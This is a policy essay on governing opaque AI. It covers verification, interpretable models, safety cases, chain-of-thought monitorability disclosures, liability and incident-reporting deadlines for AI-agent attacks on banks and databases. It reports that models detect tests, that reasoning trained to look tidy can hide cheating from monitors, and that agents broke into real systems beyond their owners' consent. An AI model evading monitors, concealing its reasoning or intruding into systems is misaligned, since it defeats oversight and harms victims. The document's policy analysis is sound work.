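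Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces a statement that Chinese and Western AI scientists agreed on in Venice. The statement divides the work of verification in a way that might suit rival states. Each developer would show its own government that its systems won't cross agreed red lines, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Once verification methods were good enough, governments would also check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The scientists wanted funding for safety and verification research to reach a third of what the world spends on AI research and development, so they evidently thought the methods needed much more work.

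People who have just lost control of a database to an AI agent need to know how it got in, whether it is still there and how to shut it out. They can learn the cause of the incident later. States accepted similar priorities after Chernobyl in a 1986 convention. It requires a state whose nuclear accident may send radiation across a border to immediately tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where, even if the cause is still unknown.

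Causes matter more for redress. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, calls for "failure transparency", meaning that when an AI system causes harm, people should be able to find out why it happened and who is responsible. Contracts and logs will usually be enough to establish who is responsible.

If "why" means tracing the harm through the model's weights, no frontier model could pass. An accident investigator would take it to mean the chain of events, the conditions that made the harm possible, and the change that would have prevented it. Good records and some repeated trials can often supply that, as they partly did for the Hugging Face break-in. The investigator's meaning seems better to write into law, because answering it also identifies what to fix.

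### Permitting only systems that can be explained

The strictest response to opacity is to keep opaque systems out of serious decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for this. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to building a black box and then explaining it, usually with a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The simpler model must be wrong in some cases, because a perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary. If it is right 90% of the time, it gives one person in ten a misleading explanation.

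A model built to imitate another can also match its outputs and still be wrong about the reasons for them. For example, a model might predict arrests from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in American data. A second model that used race instead might make nearly the same predictions. An explanation based on the second model would then be that a man was rated high-risk because he was black, although the original model had no information about his race.

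Rudin's best evidence is that readable models often lose no accuracy. COMPAS, the secret tool that some American courts use, takes in more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules did about as well. It predicted that a person would be arrested within two years if he or she was:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three previous offences
- of any age, with more than three previous offences.

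The long form also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99^130) of containing at least one error.

An algorithm found the three rules by searching for the model with the lowest value of

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, the method adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is hard for a computer, and preparing the data takes experts' time. Rudin thinks that time is a small burden compared with the harm of a flawed decision about someone's liberty.

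Later work helps show when a simple model is accurate enough. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin and colleagues, reports that black boxes are no more accurate than simple models in many domains, and that the evidence is strongest for data that fit in a table. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes this to noise. Whether the police arrest someone, for example, depends partly on chance, which no model can predict. If chance limits every model to about 70% accuracy, many different models will come close to that limit, and some of them will probably be simple.

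The welfare score is probably this sort of problem. Translating a claimant's letter isn't, because people who read Swahili mostly agree on what a sentence means, and no short list of rules translates nearly as well as a language model.

Rudin suggests that governments could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were at the same task. The EU allows opaque models but requires explanations. Rudin complained that European law didn't make clear whether those explanations had to be accurate. The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling has since settled that they must be, which partly answers the complaint. But a company can still keep its black box and, if nobody checks, give reasons taken from another model that imitates it.

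Critics worry that a ban on opaque models would remove useful systems, and Rudin concedes that it could if governments applied it too broadly. But the proposed ban applies only where an equally good interpretable model exists, and none exists for the open-ended work that frontier models do. Excluding frontier models would require a stricter rule, which would also take away the translation tool that lets the woman write to the ministry in Swahili.

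It would be better to draw the line between uses. The ministry could translate her letter with a language model, show her the result, and score her claim with rules she can read. For decisions like the score, the milder reporting rule seems worth adopting now, because the ministry would learn what, if anything, it gains from opacity. The rule would also suit a small country, since an official can check three rules by hand.

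### Access, records and a safety case

A frontier model can't meet that standard, so many researchers would instead require its developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The developer would also have to give outsiders the access and records they need to check the argument. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they have since spread to other fields, including healthcare and high-rise buildings.

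Imagine a company that sells an AI agent for finding weaknesses in its clients' computer networks. The main claim of its safety case is that the agent won't break into a system without the owner's consent, because two barriers prevent it. A filter is meant to block every address the client hasn't listed, but it lets through one forbidden attempt in 1,000. A program that monitors the agent misses one forbidden attempt in 100. If the barriers fail independently, one forbidden attempt in 100,000 gets past both.

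A reviewer who knows little about neural networks can still ask whether the filter and the monitor read the same settings file. If they do, one wrong line in it could switch off both, and the true figure might be one in 1,000. This worry is realistic because a misconfiguration connected Claude's supposed simulations to the real internet.

A safety case requires an explanation that the company can give, because its engineers have reasons for thinking the product safe and can write them down. The Venice scientists wanted safety cases for advanced systems because testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. They suggested that once a model passes an early-warning threshold, independent experts might have to approve its safety case before the developer trains it further or deploys it. Unlike a condition of sale, this requirement would cover models still in internal testing.

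Companies might write whatever satisfies the rule, a danger that safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues think current work on frontier AI could have this problem. Developers tend to argue at the end of development that their tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and test flights are only one part of the argument for their safety. In one published framework for AI, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on test evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

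Incentives make this worse. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that companies are tempted to comply superficially because pausing development is expensive. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, has criticised safety cases for their effect on how people think and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence.

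These are good reasons to be strict about safety cases, though probably not to give up on them. An explanation is harder to fake if it contains claims that could turn out to be false and if the reader can reject it. The network-testing company should have to list its assumptions: which version it tested, which files its barriers share, and how much of the agent's activity the monitor covers. A regulator could test one assumption a month, without warning. The regulator should reject a safety case that contains nothing to test. The same approach would help with the after-the-fact explanations that companies produce for compliance, which *Brokerage in the Black Box* describes as legally fragile and open to manipulation.

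Existing laws mostly require less than a safety case. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework sets out how a company plans to manage risk in general, whereas a safety case has to argue that a particular system is safe in a particular use.

The burden on small states is harder to deal with. A thorough safety case can be very long, and Barbados doesn't have the staff to review one for every model it buys. The Venice statement asks states to work towards recognising each other's frameworks. Kenya could accept another country's review of the whole document and check only the assumptions that might not hold in Kenya. If the monitor has only processed English text, a few hundred test prompts in Swahili should reveal the problem. Kenya would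 still depend on the reviewing state's honesty, so it would be safer asking for two reviews from countries that don't usually agree.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

Monitoring works better when an agent writes down what it is doing. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of chains of thought would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, had the system been running. Several groups now want companies to report whether this reasoning is staying readable. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose five disclosures:

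- access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning, with enough about the model's design to show whether hard tasks require it
- a legibility score, from 0 for unintelligible to 4 for easy to follow
- results from several kinds of faithfulness test
- the share of harmful actions that the company's monitors miss
- how much better those monitors do with the reasoning than with the actions alone.

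A company needs to report all of these because any one of them can look good while monitoring fails. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes ways to score legibility and separates it from faithfulness, since clear text can be unfaithful. One kind of faithfulness test rewords the text to check for hidden meanings. If a model solves 80% of its problems with its own reasoning and 79% after another program has paraphrased that reasoning, the exact words hardly mattered. If its score falls to 50%, the wording carried information that an ordinary reader would miss.

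The disclosures look feasible. Davies and Bearman audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that at least one company had reported each item, though none had reported them all. Raw chains of thought are the most sensitive item, because competitors could use them to train their own models and they sometimes contain dangerous information. Davies and Bearman would therefore give them only to governments, accredited researchers and similar outsiders. Developers have already shared raw chains of thought with METR under agreed terms.

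Disclosure alone doesn't stop the decline in monitorability. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", drew much criticism, and released the model anyway. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) proposes that companies warn outsiders earlier, while less monitorable designs are still prototypes. It recommends reporting a model's opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of steps the model can complete without writing anything readable.

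A standard network with 100 layers has a depth of about 100. If it passes its activity through the same layers ten times before writing any text, the depth rises to about 1,000. A company could publish its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth without revealing its design. Outsiders could confirm the figure by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report a false one. Redwood, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, would repeat the reviews about every six months.

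How hard it will be to keep AI reasoning readable depends on how much it costs developers to avoid designs that nobody can monitor. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, calls this cost the monitorability tax. If unreadable reasoning would save a company 2% of its costs, a voluntary promise to avoid it might hold. But if it would save 30%, a company that kept its promise could lose its customers to one that didn't, so only a law would hold, or only a treaty if the rival were abroad. Nobody outside the companies seems to know which figure is closer. Delaney and colleagues want governments to start building ways to verify compliance before they find out.

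Regulators could defeat their own purpose by rewarding high legibility scores. Companies might train their models to score well and get tidy reasoning that leaves out the cheating, as Google did by accident. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train reasoning to "look nice", "all else equal". A regulator should drop that qualifier and ask companies to declare any training that rewarded or penalised the reasoning.

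### Judging systems by their results

Another approach is to skip most of the explanations and hold companies responsible for what their systems do. The government tests a product before release, and whoever sells it pays for any harm it causes. The developer keeps its secrets and chooses its own precautions, which makes sense because it knows the product best. The rule still works when the technology changes. The victim has to show that the system caused the harm, but nobody has to explain why the system behaved as it did.

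A bill in New Jersey takes this approach. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that it would treat chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. The bill was still in committee in mid-November. The Pro-Human declaration similarly demands that companies not be allowed to use AI to avoid liability, and that time limits for lawsuits allow for harms that take years to appear.

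Liability gives a company reason to take precautions when it can afford the damage. If a precaution costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $200 million loss from 5% to 1%, it saves $8 million on average, so a company that has to pay for the loss will take it. But if the possible loss is $1 trillion and the company is worth $100 billion, a precaution that costs $1 billion and cuts the risk from 0.5% to 0.1% saves society $4 billion on average. It saves the company only $400 million, because the company can't lose more than it has, so a company that considers only its own losses won't pay for it. Governments therefore have to act before a catastrophe happens. The obvious way is to test models before release, but those tests have become less reliable because some models can detect them.

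Strict liability can also drive useful products off the market. Lawsuits pushed several American vaccine makers out of the business in the 1980s, and in 1986 Congress set up a scheme that compensates injured people without making them prove fault. *Brokerage in the Black Box* lists compensation schemes among the things that made drug regulation legitimate when nobody fully understood the drugs. An AI fund could likewise compensate people for harms with no clear culprit, provided careless companies had to pay more into it.

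Small states would have trouble collecting court awards from foreign developers. A court in Barbados can order an American developer to pay, but if the company has no property there, the winner may have to start again in an American court. A buyer with some leverage could ask the developer for a deposit as part of the contract.

### When an agent breaks into a foreign bank

In late September 2026, somebody began attacking South Korean banks with the help of AI agents. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, including incomes and borrowing histories. Investigators found 33 internet addresses linked to at least 12 countries.

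Officials suspected a tool called Artex, which a Chinese developer had put online for anyone to download. It automates penetration testing, in which experts attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Artex has no language model of its own and connects to other companies' models (The Straits Times, *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack*, 2026). According to the security firm CrowdStrike, the attacker used it alongside Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and models from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and the makers of Grok (Lee, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, 2026). The attack therefore involved products from at least four companies in two countries, besides Artex.

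A rule that permitted only explainable systems would not have protected the banks, because the attacker would have kept using opaque models abroad even if South Korea had banned them at home. Explaining the models would not have helped the police much either, since a person probably told the agents to break in.

Records were more useful. The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike found a suspect's personal details while analysing AI coding sessions and the attacker's infrastructure. A duty to keep such records would make finds like this depend less on luck, although someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer leaves no record with any company. Safety cases would have helped less. Each company could have written a sound one for its own product without considering an attacker who combined several products,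 and a person who posts free code online is unlikely to write one.

Liability would have left most of the victims unpaid. The developer of Artex denied responsibility for any illegal use and took the code offline. Paying 68,000 people $100 each would cost $6.8 million, which a 26-year-old probably doesn't have. The model companies could each blame the others. Even a law like New Jersey's would not have helped, because it protects chatbot users, and the banks' customers weren't using a chatbot. The international fund for victims of oil-tanker spills may be a better approach. Companies that receive oil by sea pay into it, and it can compensate victims when the shipowner can't.

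Responsibility is easier to assign when a developer's own agent does the damage. Australian officials said in September that OpenAI agents had hacked a Medicare database with data on most of the country's citizens. OpenAI told them only several weeks later, through a generic public email address. The company has since apologised and changed its procedures to notify victims quickly, and it cited a recent suspected breach that it disclosed within 48 hours.

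That case suggests a 48-hour deadline is realistic. The other deadlines below are inferences about what a victim could use and what a company could manage.

| Deadline | Who discloses | To whom | What |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As soon as they notice | Whoever runs the agent, or any company that spots it | The bank and its country's incident team | How the agent got in, which addresses and accounts it used, and how to block it |
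| 48 hours | Every company whose model or tool the agent used | Its own government, which informs the injured state | The versions and accounts involved, and confirmation that the logs are safe |
| One week | The government of the country the attack seems to come from | The injured state | A named contact, and whether it will secure the evidence |
| One month | The companies | Investigators, in confidence | Session records, unedited chains of thought, and which safeguards were on |
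| Six months | An independent investigator | The public, with redactions | What happened, the cause as far as anyone can tell, and what has changed |

Where a country has no incident team, a regional one would have to take the warning for it.

If a developer's own agent had broken into the bank, the injured state would know from the start which company was responsible, and would mainly want to know why it happened. If the agent took the bank for a simulation, that suggests a badly run test, whereas if it knew the bank was real and carried on, that is a reason to withdraw the model. The unedited chain of thought is probably the best evidence of which happened, if the model still writes its reasoning in words people can follow.

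By early October, South Korea had good reason to think that the attacker had used these tools and was probably in China, but not that the Chinese government was behind the attack or that the model makers had been careless. Addresses in 12 countries prove little, because hackers routinely work through other people's computers. A government is normally responsible for its own agencies and for private people who act on its instructions or under its control, but the police didn't yet know whether they were looking for one person or a group. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case.

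If South Korea asked China for records and China refused, the refusal would be weak evidence of state involvement under present rules. Suppose South Korea puts the chance of state involvement at 10% and expects a guilty government to refuse 90% of the time. Innocent governments also dislike foreign police, so suppose they refuse 60% of the time. A refusal then raises the chance of state involvement only to 14%. If states had agreed on a duty to answer, and innocent governments refused only 10% of the time, the same refusal would raise it to 50%. The duty would therefore be useful even against a government that broke it. A 50% chance wouldn't justify reprisals, but it would be a good reason to ask allies what their intelligence services knew.
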